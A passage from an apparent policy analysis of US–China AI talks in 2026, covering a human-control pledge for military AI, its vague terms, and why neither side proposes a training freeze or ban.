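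Talks became more frequent in the autumn of 2026. Xinhua described the September exchanges as "candid, in-depth and constructive" in a report carried by China Daily, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). After Xi's visit to the White House that month, the American government announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for reporting incidents. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

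The dialogue would not restrict anyone's AI development. War on the Rocks stresses that it includes no verification or enforcement and would not change the balance of AI power. The article compares it to the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963. Both sides can want a hotline while continuing to arm. The article also says that a false, AI-generated intelligence report nearly caused a war between the United States and China during the American campaign against Iran, which helps explain why both countries would want a hotline.

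On 19 November Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes him as adding that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions".

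Taken literally, this would restrict the PLA far more than the nuclear statement does. It could rule out software that assigns missiles to ships without a commander's approval, and perhaps swarms that choose their own targets. But the exact terms of the commitment are unclear. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that it appears in no written statement from the talks. According to Xinhua, as relayed by Rediff, Xi said only that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and "ensure that AI remains under human control". *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how the understanding would work in practice.

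Beijing's published wording therefore leaves the PLA nearly all its options. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the PLA has sought to use AI to speed up its decisions and act before its adversaries can. China's current five-year plan also gives AI a central place and includes a call to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology. This suggests that Chinese leaders value AI highly for targeting and command and expect to keep developing it.

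None of the statements above proposes a limit on training, though Beijing might have proposed one by now if it believed a freeze would help it. This is weak evidence that Chinese leaders do not think R is strongly negative, or that they don't trust the United States to comply. It is weak because Washington has shown no interest in a freeze (Trump has said that "whoever wins AI wins"), and because asking for one would mean admitting that China was behind.

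Each government may believe that it would lose more. Suppose Chinese planners accept the numbers in the lower half of the first table and American planners accept those in the upper half. China would expect a relative cost of 1.4 and the United States one of −2.2, so each would think the ban favoured the other. They can't both be right, but armed forces tend to be optimistic about their own plans for new technology, and neither side could prove the other wrong without revealing those plans.

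MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) answers worries about relative gains differently. It argues that rivals have often made great sacrifices to work together against a more serious threat, and that superintelligence would be such a threat. One of its examples is the alliance the Chinese Communists and Nationalists formed against Japan in the 1930s, during their civil war.

If both governments came to fear superintelligence that much, a small military advantage would matter less to them, but it would still matter. The Communists and Nationalists went back to fighting each other soon after Japan's defeat, and the Communists won partly because they had grown much stronger during the war. Given the PLA's own history, Chinese planners would have good reason to ask where each side would stand when a ban ended.
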